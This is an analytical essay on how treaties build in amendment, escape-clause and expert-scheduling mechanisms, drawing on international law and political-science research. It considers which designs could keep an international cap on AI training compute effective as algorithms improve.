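# Built-in adjustment mechanisms in treaties as precedents for an AI agreement

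## How treaties are changed and why AI limits go out of date

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties contain rules for their own revision, so that member states can tighten a limit, add an item to a list or settle what a word covers without renegotiating the whole text. Some of these built-in adjustment mechanisms are used often. Governments have amended the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which sets safety rules for ships, 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times, according to Bélanger and Morin's *Treaty amendment procedures* (2023). The mechanisms matter for artificial intelligence because several authors have drafted international agreements that would cap the development of advanced AI, and a cap that is effective when signed may have very little effect a few years later.

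### One change, from proposal to entry into force

Suppose 90 states have joined a treaty that limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Each is a party, meaning a state (or the European Union, which can also join treaties) that the treaty legally binds. After two years, one party decides that the limit has become too loose and proposes an amendment, a formal change to the treaty's text, that would cut the limit to a tenth of its current level.

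The proposal goes to all the other parties, normally through the treaty's secretariat (its permanent office), according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for governments. A single party usually can't veto the proposal at this point, but it can still fail if the parties don't act on it. Under some treaties, the parties must first indicate whether they want a meeting to consider the proposal.

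Adoption is the decision that fixes the text of the amendment, before it binds anyone. The voting rule determines who can block adoption. Under unanimity, any one of the 90 parties can. If the rule is two thirds of those present and voting, and all 90 vote, 60 must vote yes and 31 can block. In practice, parties often avoid voting and adopt by consensus, which means that no party formally objects. Bélanger and Morin add that the voting rule still matters then, because the parties consider how a vote would probably go.

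If 75 parties vote yes, the text is adopted but does not yet bind anyone. States then decide whether to ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. A government usually first seeks approval from its parliament, or whatever body its constitution requires, and the state passes any laws it needs to carry out the change. The government then deposits a signed document with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records (often the UN Secretary-General). Domestic approval has no international effect until that deposit, so either a legislature that refuses approval or a government that never sends the document can stop the change for its own state. The *Treaty Handbook* notes that states generally face no time limit for ratifying a treaty they have signed. If the treaty sets no deadline for ratifying amendments either, a state that voted yes could still be undecided ten years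 later without breaking any rule.

An amendment enters into force when it becomes binding on those it covers. Treaties commonly require a certain number of ratifications for this. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, requires acceptance by three quarters of its parties and then a wait of about 90 days. Under that rule, the imaginary treaty, with its 90 parties, would need 68 acceptances, so 23 parties could block the lower limit by doing nothing, even if none of them had voted against it. If a treaty does not fix the date for counting parties, the Secretary-General counts them as they stand when the acceptances come in, which the United Nations' handbook on final clauses describes as a "moving target". If ten more states joined the imaginary treaty in the meantime, the number needed would rise from 68 to 75.

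### What happens when a treaty has no rules of its own

Drafters can choose all of those numbers. Where they don't, the default rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, under the same rules as for a new treaty. Every state that helped to draw up the text must consent to its adoption, unless they meet at an international conference, where two thirds of those voting can adopt it. The amendment enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. Article 40 adds that every party must be notified of the proposal and may take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating the result.

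Under Article 40(4), the provision with the largest consequences, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. The old text continues to apply between that party and those that have accepted the amendment, so two versions of one treaty can be in force at the same time.

In the imaginary case, let states A and B accept the lower limit while C refuses. A and B now owe each other the lower limit. C owes everybody the old limit and nothing more. A's developers must therefore stop at a tenth of the computation that C's developers may use, and A has no legal complaint about it. (A state that joins later gets both versions, unless it declares otherwise: the amended treaty with A and B, the original one with C.)

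When an amendment binds only the states that accept it, the resulting split is sometimes merely absurd. The amendment that enlarged the expert committee of the Convention on the Rights of the Child from ten members to eighteen took effect in 2002 and on paper covered only the states that had accepted it. According to the handbook on final clauses, the committee would have had ten members for some states and eighteen for others, so the parties sensibly treated the change as binding on all of them. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals is a more worrying parallel. Its parties added 20 substances to an original list of 12, but when Bélanger and Morin checked, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. The parties could not simply treat these additions as binding on everyone, because those states may have had reasons not to accept them. A limit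 on AI would be much more like the list of chemicals than the size of the committee, and a split would do most damage if a state where large training runs take place were still bound by the old version.

Article 41 lets two or more parties change a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and duties nor undermines the treaty's purpose. A legal commentary, *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties*, explains that amending a treaty with many parties can be so cumbersome that some states would rather move ahead on their own, perhaps to a higher standard. But Bélanger and Morin, following the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée, write that the provision does not seem to match any actual diplomatic practice.

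A party that dislikes the direction of a treaty may also leave it if the treaty has an exit clause or all the other parties agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention permits it only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

### Ways around a full renegotiation

Treaties that rely on the fallback rules rarely change. Bélanger and Morin studied 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, of which 335 had amendment rules. Governments had amended the treaties with such rules 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without. The rules don't account for all of this fourteenfold gap, since negotiators who expect change are more likely to include them, but the gap fits the idea that agreeing on a procedure in advance makes change easier.

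Seven routes recur in the treaties that have one:

- In a binding vote, a large enough majority changes a limit for every party without ratification, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do for ozone-depleting chemicals already on its lists.
- Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, and some treaties add an opt-out, which is a party's right to refuse one change while staying in the treaty.
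- A ratified amendment alters one part of the text and leaves the rest alone, though states must still consent to it one by one.
- At a review conference the parties meet periodically to examine how the treaty is working, and those of the Biological Weapons Convention use theirs to discuss new science, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).
- Through an agreed interpretation the parties leave the words as they are and settle what those words cover, and the Vienna Convention requires later readers to take such an agreement into account.
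- In a pledge cycle each party sets its own target and comes back every few years with a new one, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- A joint commission is a standing body of officials from both sides of a two-party treaty, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the one under START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, settled questions of implementation by consensus.

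### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

The imaginary treaty sets a compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Domestic law already includes such thresholds, such as the one of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, in the European Union's AI Act. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP and regulation from $10^{21}$ FLOP upwards.

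Governments care about what a model can do, which is hard to establish before the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate in advance how much computation training will take. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using computation as a stand-in for capability: inspectors can quantify and detect it, suppliers can deny it to particular buyers, and only a few firms make the chips. Training computation has also predicted fairly well how good a model will be, but the relation between computation and capability changes over time.

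Better algorithms produce the same capability from less computation. Suppose that when the treaty is signed, only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP can give serious help to someone designing a pathogen, and the negotiators set the limit there for that reason. Researchers then find training methods that are ten times as efficient. An equally capable model now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the limit, so a developer can build it without breaking the treaty. To restore the original protection, the parties have to cut the limit to $10^{24}$ FLOP, but 23 parties could hold up that amendment indefinitely by doing nothing.

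The speed at which this happens is disputed, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The same paper describes a limit on what revision can achieve. As the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks, developers can train one on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors, and if a single consumer graphics card ever sufficed, no threshold would help. A good revision rule therefore delays the point at which thresholds stop working, and the length of the delay depends on things outside the treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a broader criticism from Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That is a strong argument against a number that nobody can change, but a weaker one against a number that the parties can revise easily.

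Computation spent after training is a separate problem. Running a finished model, which researchers call inference, uses computation, and users can often get better results by letting the model use more, for instance by having it reason at greater length or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training computation and none to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below the limit might therefore perform like one trained above it. The gains are limited, though, and an older model given 100,000 times its usual computation may be unable to make good use of most of it. Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by giving an existing model further training, which typically takes less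 than 1% of the computation of the original run.

The parties can respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute threshold. That does much less about inference, because the treaty measures the wrong thing, or at least not everything it should, so the parties would have to change the definition of what counts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests covering every model above $10^{26}$ FLOP, as well as models above some smaller figure, such as $10^{24}$, if their developers have trained them further to benefit from heavy computation in use. Simply adding inference to the total would be awkward, because the same model could then fall on either side of the line depending on how long somebody runs it. *Beyond Training* would keep training thresholds as a first screen to pick out models for closer attention, which seems about right.

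### Limits that turn out too strict

So far, all the pressure has been to tighten limits, but there could also be reasons to loosen them. Negotiators might set the first limit too low, later evidence might show that some class of models is harmless, or safety methods might improve enough to make a ban pointless. A threshold that falls year after year will also start to catch ordinary research and commerce. Miotti's draft allows for part of this by letting a future international agency lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. This is a relaxation condition, meaning a condition that must be met before an AI agreement's limits are loosened.

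If a treaty doesn't say how its limits can be loosened, the default rules in Article 40 apply. Suppose A and B accept a higher limit but C refuses. The old text still applies between A and C, so A still owes C the stricter limit. On a plain reading of Article 40, then, one reluctant party can escape a tightening and can also hold all the others to a limit they have come to regard as needless. A government that foresees this has good reason to insist on a weak limit at the start. Making limits easy to relax is also risky, because every party with ambitious developers would press for higher limits at every meeting.

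Drafters need rules that let limits tighten as capabilities grow without driving out the few states whose developers can reach them. Some evidence suggests that those states will be the hardest to satisfy. In Bélanger and Morin's survey of environmental treaties, treaties among states of very unequal economic size were less likely to contain amendment rules, and the rules they did contain tended to protect each state's control over changes. Bélanger and Morin infer that powerful states dislike agreements that others can amend without their assent. This finding is a correlation that uses national income to stand in for power, and it may not carry over to AI. If it does, the states with the most computing power will be the most opposed to quick revision.

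## Deciding how much flexibility to build in

Before drafters write any revision procedure, they have to decide how easily the agreement should change. Political scientists have a theory about that choice, called rational design. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states deliberately choose a treaty's features to solve problems that an outside observer can identify. On this view, treaties differ because the problems behind them differ in how strongly states are tempted to cheat, how much they disagree over dividing the gains, how many states are involved, and how much they know about how the treaty will affect them.

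The theory assumes that states pursue their own interests, care enough about the future for cooperation to be possible, find negotiation burdensome, and dislike risk (so they prefer a certain result to a gamble with the same average). On that basis, Koremenos and colleagues put forward sixteen conjectures, three of them about flexibility. The most relevant to AI is that states build in more flexibility when they are less certain about the consequences of what they and others do. A rigid treaty might turn out badly for them, and refusing to sign would forgo the benefits, so a treaty they can adjust is an attractive compromise. If the uncertainty is high and the expected benefit low, they won't sign a rigid treaty. Flexibility doesn't help with uncertainty about whether other states are cheating, so a government that suspects a rival of hiding a training run needs inspectors.

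Koremenos and colleagues distinguish adaptive from transformative flexibility. Adaptive flexibility gives a party relief from a rule without changing the rule. The main example is the escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation temporarily under stated conditions. A government might use one to raise tariffs when steel imports surge. Transformative flexibility changes the rule itself, through a clause that allows renegotiation or an expiry date that forces it. Commodity agreements typically lapse after five to seven years, and members have to negotiate again if they want to continue. A compute threshold that better algorithms have made outdated needs transformative flexibility, because the number is wrong for every party and relief for one wouldn't fix it.

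Flexibility also has drawbacks. Parties can read an escape clause more broadly than its drafters intended, and renegotiation lets a party block the whole bargain until it gets a bigger share. Both problems get worse as membership grows, so Koremenos and colleagues expect less flexibility in larger treaties. They point out that the forty or so members of a commodity agreement renegotiate it much less often than the G-7 countries renegotiate their monetary agreements. In an AI treaty with 90 parties, high uncertainty would favor frequent revision, but the large membership would weigh against it. States in that position may let a central institution either police the use of escape clauses or adjust the terms.

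### A limited term and a second negotiation

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos used a formal model to make the case for renegotiation in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). The model considers states that are unsure how an agreement will divide its gains and can find out only by living under it. According to a blogger's detailed notes on the article, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), two states first agree on the division they expect, which reflects their bargaining power. They then choose between a single agreement covering two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. After the first period, they look at what each has gained and update their beliefs. If they chose the shorter term, they then renegotiate to restore the division they originally intended.

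An example with invented numbers shows why renegotiation can be worthwhile. Suppose an agreement produces gains of 100 in each of two periods, and the two states intend to share them equally. One of them will actually get 70 and the other 30, but nobody knows which. Under a two-period agreement, a state ends up with either 140 or 60. If they renegotiate halfway to restore the equal split, it ends up with 120 or 80. The average is 100 either way, but the worst case is much better, so a state that dislikes risk will give up some of its gains to renegotiate. Now suppose the likely error is small, with shares of 52 and 48, and renegotiation reduces each side's gains by 2. The two-period agreement yields 104 or 96, and the renegotiated one yields 100 or 96. Renegotiation lowers the best case without improving the worst, so the states should sign the two-period agreement and not renegotiate.

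The choice therefore depends on how uncertain the division of gains is, how much the states dislike risk and what renegotiation costs. It also depends on noise, meaning everything else that affects outcomes at the same time. If a state does badly in the first period and can't tell whether the treaty or a recession was responsible, it has learned little, and a second negotiation may correct the wrong thing. Koremenos predicts that uncertainty about the gains makes a limited term more attractive and noise makes it less so. The full version of the model has an unlimited time horizon, and states that choose a trial period also choose its length before settling on an agreement of indefinite duration. Her case study is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members met every few years to review it. Some had feared that the treaty would get in the way of European integration, and they learned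 from experience that it didn't.

A limited term should also make the first negotiation easier. James Fearon, another political scientist, argued that states bargain harder over a durable agreement because they will live with the result for longer. If they know they will renegotiate in five years, an unfavourable division matters less.

Two features of the model fit AI badly. First, the renegotiation reflects what the states have learned but not changes in their bargaining power. In the few years it takes to learn who gains from an AI limit, the lead in AI could also change, and a state that has pulled ahead has little reason to restore the original split. Second, experience can permanently settle the uncertainty in the model, whereas each new generation of AI systems would bring new uncertainty. Koremenos and colleagues offer the Antarctic Treaty as an example of learning. For its first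 thirty years, the parties could change it only unanimously; after that, any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. That schedule may suit Antarctica, but AI changes faster, so an AI limit would need its easiest revision procedure near the start.

Learning can also destroy an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two participants who can leave at any time and don't initially know which of them the agreement favours. Each stays while optimistic and leaves once sufficiently convinced that it is the loser, and a single departure ends the agreement. As a result, agreements generally last either too long or not long enough. Vague terms make them last longer because the loser takes more time to find out that it is losing. Participants in this model can only stay or quit, whereas those in Koremenos's can also adjust the terms, which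 explains much of the difference between their results. If both models are roughly right, the first renegotiation has to come late enough for the parties to have learned something but early enough that the loser hasn't left.

### An escape clause at a price

Renegotiating a whole treaty is a heavy remedy for a problem that affects one country for one year. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models a lighter one, the escape clause. In the model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but each faces domestic pressure that changes unpredictably over time. Each knows its own current pressure but not the other's, and neither can predict its own future pressure. In each period, a government can keep to the agreement, raise its barriers under the escape clause and publicly accept a penalty, or raise them without accepting the penalty.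 If it accepts the penalty, the other government tolerates the lapse, since it may want to use the clause itself one day. If it raises barriers without accepting the penalty, cooperation ends permanently.

The size of the penalty decides whether this works, as a much simplified version with invented numbers shows:

- Each country gains 3 a year while both keep to the rules.
- Suspending the rules brings a government an extra 1 in an ordinary year and an extra 11 in a bad one, and costs the other country 6.
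- Each country has a one-in-five chance of a bad year, independently of the other.
- Governments value each year at three quarters of the year before, so 1 a year from next year onwards is worth 3 today.

After a breach, both countries suspend the rules every year, which gives them 0 on average. Without an escape clause, a government in a bad year breaks the treaty, because complying would mean giving up 11 now to protect a future worth at most 9. Adding a clause changes this outcome.

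| Penalty for suspending | Ordinary year | Bad year | Fate of the agreement | Total value to each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | suspends | suspends | survives on paper only | 0 |
| 4 | keeps the rules | pays and suspends | lasts | 12.8 |
| 10 | keeps the rules | breaks the treaty | ends after about three years on average | 7.7 |

At a penalty of 4, each country can expect 3.2 a year in the long run, which makes its future under the agreement worth 9.6, so it makes sense to pay 4 to keep it. At a penalty of 10, that future would be worth only 6, so no government would pay the penalty. The highest penalty a government would pay in this example is 7.5. Above that, no government would use the escape clause, and the treaty has the same value as one without a clause. An escape clause with no penalty is worse than either, because every country would suspend the treaty every year and it would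 have no effect.

Rosendorff and Milner prove that the two countries can always find a penalty that leaves them at least as well off as they would be with no clause. Impatient governments need a low penalty because they put less value on preserving the agreement. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, because a government pays it to protect its own standing. The treaty body only has to check that the government paid and tell the others. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements in which each government privately knows how much political pressure it faces. Its partners then can't easily tell whether an emergency is real, so a penalty also helps by making a government less likely to invent one.

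Rosendorff and Milner's model covers only two identical countries. They acknowledge that a government whose industries can easily capture it would want a lower penalty than one that can resist them, but they leave the bargain between two such governments for later work. They also treat political pressure as coming from outside the model. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, a paper that builds the politics into the standard trade model, objects that this misses important features of how escape clauses work. Under an AI agreement, a company that knows its government can buy a year's exemption from a training limit would have a good reason to lobby for one, so the escape clause could create some of the pressure it is supposed to relieve.

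An escape clause seems a poor fit for a limit on AI training. A government can impose a tariff and remove it a year later, but a model trained above the limit during a suspension still exists when the suspension ends, and so do its copies. An escape clause would suit duties whose suspension does no lasting harm, such as the deadline for a report or the date by which a country must have its licensing system running.

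### How well the theory fits actual treaties

Limited terms are common. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. These figures fit poorly with the familiar view that states make their promises credible by binding themselves. They don't show that uncertainty is the reason for the limits, though, and some agreements may end for ordinary reasons, as a loan does when the borrower has repaid it.

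Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tests the reason more directly. The uncertainty she studies comes from events after signature that no state controls, which is closer to the situation with AI than a single unknown about who gains. She predicts that states will set an end date more often when uncertainty is greater and when they dislike risk more, and less often when doing so is more burdensome. She tests these predictions on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reports strong support for them. Random sampling is a strength because theorists of treaty design could otherwise pick treaties that fit their theories. However, the result is a pattern across very different subjects, so it doesn't tell a drafter how much longer any particular treaty would have lasted with a different term.

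States seldom give themselves unlimited flexibility. A UC Santa Barbara (2017) announcement of a lecture by Koremenos describes her finding that broad flexibility provisions tend to come with smaller provisions that restrict states, such as a waiting period before they can use the flexibility. This fits the reasoning behind escape clauses, which must place some burden on the states that use them.

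Rosendorff and Milner rely mostly on counts of how often governments used escape clauses. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that later became part of the World Trade Organization, offers several ways to protect an industry from imports. A government that used the escape clause proper had to compensate the exporting countries or accept their retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the anti-dumping clause, which has no such requirement, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The pattern is similar in the United States, where escape clause cases never averaged more than eleven a year, while anti-dumping and related subsidy cases reached an average of ninety-two a year in the early 1980s.

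The numbers fit the model's prediction, but the comparison is imperfect because the clauses differ in more than the burden they put on the government. The escape clause also required the strictest proof that imports had caused serious injury. Hansen and Prusa, two economists whose figures Rosendorff and Milner use, think American firms avoided it because they were unlikely to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms were unlikely to win because granting relief was so burdensome for the government. That is plausible, but the counts alone can't show whether it is right.

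What governments did next is, to my mind at least as a matter of logic, better evidence.

In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, negotiators tried to get countries to use the escape clause again. They banned one of the easier substitutes, in which exporters "voluntarily" restrained their own sales, and they removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. The theory largely predicts this behavior, in which negotiators adjust the penalty for using a clause because too few governments use it.

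Arms control is the closer parallel to AI, and escape clauses are rare in arms control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let a party withdraw after giving notice, but none seems to allow a temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises over arms control, since the public is less involved and the military often helps to negotiate. Another explanation is that a year of unrestricted missile building would be very hard to undo. A year of unrestricted AI development would probably be hard to undo too, but leaders would probably face more domestic surprises, as they do in trade, because the companies affected are large and well organised.

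### Selection, power and copying

Even a random sample of treaties leaves out the negotiations that failed. Rosendorff and Milner cite several scholars who believe that many countries would never have signed GATT without its safeguards. Those scholars may well be right, but nobody can observe a GATT without safeguards. The same problem affects the claim that flexible terms prevent breaches. Koremenos argues that breaches are rare because states chose terms that make breaches unnecessary, but they would also be rare if states promised only what they were going to do anyway.

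A different objection is that strong states get the terms they want and theorists then describe the result as a solution to a shared problem. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) finds rational design a "weak and incomplete" explanation for the spread of informal international bodies. The GATT escape clause gives the objection some support, since it closely followed American practice, largely because the United States insisted. Koremenos and colleagues answer that states would not fight so hard over design if power settled everything. They note that Germany and Japan have never been able to reverse the 1944–45 decision that denied them permanent seats on the UN Security Council. This example shows that rules can outlast the balance of power that produced them, but not that the rules were originally a joint solution.

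Copying is harder to deal with. International anti-dumping and safeguard clauses often borrowed from domestic laws, such as Canada's 1904 anti-dumping law and the United States' 1947 safeguard clause. Koremenos and colleagues count imitation as rational design when states borrow features that work well in similar settings. This is reasonable if the negotiators checked that the settings were similar, but if every borrowed clause counts, it is hard to say what evidence could refute the theory. Alexander Wendt, whom they invited to comment on the project, made the related complaint that they had not directly compared their explanation with rival explanations.

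### Tightening over an objection

Even if the theory holds up, it offers much less help with the problem AI drafters care about most, which is how to tighten limits as algorithms improve. An escape clause can only loosen an obligation. A limited term lets the parties adopt a stricter rule when it ends, but they have to agree to it, and a party that prefers a weak limit can wait. If talks fail, the old limit either expires or stays in force while better algorithms steadily weaken it, and both outcomes suit that party. Only a limit that tightens automatically unless the parties agree otherwise would put pressure on that party to negotiate.

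Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that individual states lose control over a treaty as its membership grows, because a treaty can hardly act when every member has a veto. Their example is the European Union's move towards majority voting as it expanded. But they also expect states to keep vetoes, or at least demand large majorities, when they are unsure about the future. So the uncertainty that makes an adjustable AI limit desirable also makes each government want the power to block the adjustment. They further expect the states that matter most to a treaty's success to demand more control over it, as the permanent members of the Security Council did. This is consistent with Bélanger and Morin's findings about powerful states and amendment rules.

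Koremenos and colleagues argue that a state may agree to be outvoted because it gains from the others' inability to block decisions, and can leave if things go badly enough. They draw on the political theorist Brian Barry, who showed that majority voting serves everyone best, on average, when the same sort of question recurs and the voters are in similar positions. Decisions about an AI limit would recur, but the voters would be in very different positions, since each tightening would fall on the same few states with the most advanced developers. Those states couldn't expect to make up for losing one vote by winning the next, so they would need some other reason to accept the rule and stay.

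## Choosing what can be changed and who decides

A government that insists on a veto over a treaty's purpose may still let a majority decide how inspectors take measurements. Drafters can therefore put the purpose, main duties, institutions and exit rules in the articles, and use an annex for the lists, quotas or technical rules that the articles refer to. The annex can have its own amendment rule. The wildlife trade convention CITES, for example, restricts trade in the species listed in its appendices, so the parties can protect another animal without amending the articles.

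An annex can contain a treaty's central terms. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, puts the limits on each developed country's emissions in an annex. An AI treaty could likewise put its most contested number in an annex by banning training runs "above the limit in Annex A". Drafters therefore have to pick a voting rule for each annex separately.

### Four families of amendment rules

Bélanger and Morin provide the best map of the options. Their survey found 491 separate amendment procedures in 335 environmental agreements, and 163 of those procedures applied only to annexes. They coded each procedure on three points:

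- Adoption could require unanimity or a majority, counted among all parties or only among those present and voting.
- Entry into force could require acceptance by every party or by a stated majority, or it could follow automatically unless one party, or a stated minority, objected.
- Coverage, meaning whom the change binds, could extend to the parties that accept it, to all that don't object, to all that choose to stay in the treaty, or simply to everyone.

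A clause could also be silent on any of these points, and Bélanger and Morin then used the Vienna Convention's default rules. The scheme allows 124 combinations, and they found 52 of them in real treaties. They grouped these into four families by how much control each party keeps.

Under a Hard Veto, an amendment binds no party until every party has consented. Under the 2013 agreement on marine oil pollution in the Arctic, for example, all the parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it takes effect 120 days after the last party reports that it has finished its domestic procedures.

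A Soft Veto lets any party block adoption, but a party that fails to ratify afterwards exempts only itself. For example, amendments to the international treaty on plant genetic resources for food need consensus, then ratification by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only those that ratify. Bélanger and Morin point out that this arrangement encourages empty promises, since a government can avoid an awkward public "no" by agreeing to the text and never ratifying it.

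In a Soft Majority procedure, no single party can block an amendment, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The UN climate convention, for example, allows three quarters of those voting to adopt an amendment if attempts at consensus fail. The amendment then takes effect, for the parties that have accepted it, once three quarters of the parties have done so.

The Hard Majority family removes the exemption. Once enough members of the International Tropical Timber Agreement have ratified an amendment, the rest have 90 days to ratify it or they cease to be members. The agreement that set up the Global Crop Diversity Trust is stricter, because ratification by two thirds of the parties binds all of them and the clause provides no exit.

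| Family | Can one party block the change for all? | Can one party stay in under the old rule? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | No | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, at adoption | Yes | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | No | No | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

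More than half of the procedures let a single party stop a change for everyone. Newer treaties are more likely to have an amendment procedure, but the procedures have not become looser over time. Only 16 can bind a party that neither consents to a change nor leaves the treaty, and most of those concern minor matters. A few, such as the simple majority rule in the African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty, allow important changes, but Bélanger and Morin found that nobody had ever used them.

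Annexes are easier to amend than articles. Of the procedures that apply only to annexes, 53% are Soft Majority. Bélanger and Morin think this makes sense because differences between parties do less harm when they concern quotas or technical standards than when they concern a treaty's institutions. That is probably true of many environmental lists, but not of a compute threshold, because one major AI state still following the old threshold could undo much of the benefit of the change. An AI limit may therefore belong in an annex so that it can be changed quickly, but it would need a rule that few annexes have, under which changes bind every party, as in the Montreal Protocol.

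### Reading the amendment counts

Governments have amended about a quarter of the treaties that have an amendment procedure and about 4% of those that don't. These shares come from dividing the average number of amendments across all treaties (1.42 with a procedure and 0.10 without) by the average among treaties amended at least once, which Bélanger and Morin put at 5.58 and 2.33.

Other differences between the treaties, besides the negotiators' expectation of change, could explain part of the gap. Treaties with a procedure have more members (a median of 13, against 6), and larger treaties may generate more proposals. Their subjects may also differ. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties, found that those restricting economic activity also had more amendments. It attributes this partly to interest groups that press for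 new commitments.

Soft Veto treaties have fewer amendments than Hard Veto treaties, which is another reason for caution. If easier rules alone produced more amendments, they would have more. However, treaties with amendment procedures are newer on average, so governments have had less time to amend them, and the raw gap may understate the procedures' effect.

### When two states dominate

To measure inequality between parties, Bélanger and Morin take the richest party's share of the group's total GDP and subtract the share it would have if all were equal. The median is 0.23 for agreements with an amendment procedure and 0.30 for those without. Hard Veto treaties include many of the most unequal groups. The United States and Russia also appear more often in Hard Veto treaties, while China is more associated with Soft Majority ones. China has mostly joined very large agreements, where Soft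 Majority procedures are common, so this association doesn't show that it prefers majority voting.

This measure captures one dominant state much better than two. Suppose a treaty has 90 parties and the richest has 35% of their combined income. The score is about 0.34 whether the other 65% is spread evenly or a rival also has 35% of the total. A treaty between two equal powers would score zero, and the survey excludes two-party treaties. The finding therefore gives some reason to expect the United States and China each to want a veto, but no guidance on how they would treat each other's vetoes.

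Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, a majority can amend the treaty for all parties, including those that voted against, provided that the "Original Parties" agree. These are the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which all had nuclear weapons. Under a similar rule for AI, the two leading states, the United States and China, would each have a veto, and everyone else would accept majority decisions. This would prevent 88 smaller parties from each having a veto, but either leading state could still block a tighter limit, and a state that caught up later would presumably demand a veto too.

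Weighted voting is less rigid. The tropical timber agreement divides its members into producers and consumers, gives each side 1,000 votes and allocates them partly by share of the timber market. An amendment needs acceptance from members with 75% of the votes on each side, so any country with more than a quarter of its side's votes can block it. If an AI treaty allocated votes by share of the world's AI chips, the leading states would have a veto only as long as they led. But governments would also gain votes by buying chips, which is a poor incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI development.

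### Letting a smaller body decide on expert advice

The parties themselves decide in both of those designs, but international drug control gives the decision to a smaller group. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, in the Centre for International Law's copy, has very different rules for changing its articles and its lists of drugs. If the UN's Economic and Social Council circulates a proposed change to an article and even one party rejects it within eighteen months, the change doesn't take effect, and the Council can only decide whether to call a conference. It is much easier to change the four schedules that list the drugs, which work as annexes.

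Any party to the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, or the World Health Organization (WHO), can propose listing a new drug. WHO then assesses whether the drug can cause dependence or similar harm, and whether actual or likely abuse is enough to justify international control. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, makes the decision. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) explains that 36 of the 53 must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The listing binds each party 180 days after the Secretary-General announces it, without ratification. The *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* entry in the United Nations' treaty register lists 184 parties, so at least 131 of them have no vote.

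Under the Convention, the Commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it can weigh economic, social and legal factors and depart from WHO's recommendation. The older 1961 convention on narcotic drugs gives the same 53 governments less freedom, since they can only accept or reject the recommendation. But its process is quicker, because a decision needs only a simple majority of those voting and takes effect for each party as soon as that party receives notice.

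A party that objects to a listing under the 1971 Convention can ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision, which stays in effect during the review. It can also give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It must then state its reasons and still apply a minimum set, which for most schedules includes licensing manufacturers and obeying import and export rules. This partial opt-out would adapt well to AI. For example, a party that couldn't accept a lower compute threshold might still have to license and report every training run between the new threshold and the old one.

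Some domestic politics still takes place, but before the vote. In its *International Drug Scheduling* notice, the FDA asked the public to comment on WHO's latest recommendations to help officials prepare the American position. The Council of the European Union notes that any change to the schedules directly alters the scope of common EU rules. Legislatures have in effect approved in advance whatever the Commission on Narcotic Drugs later adds.

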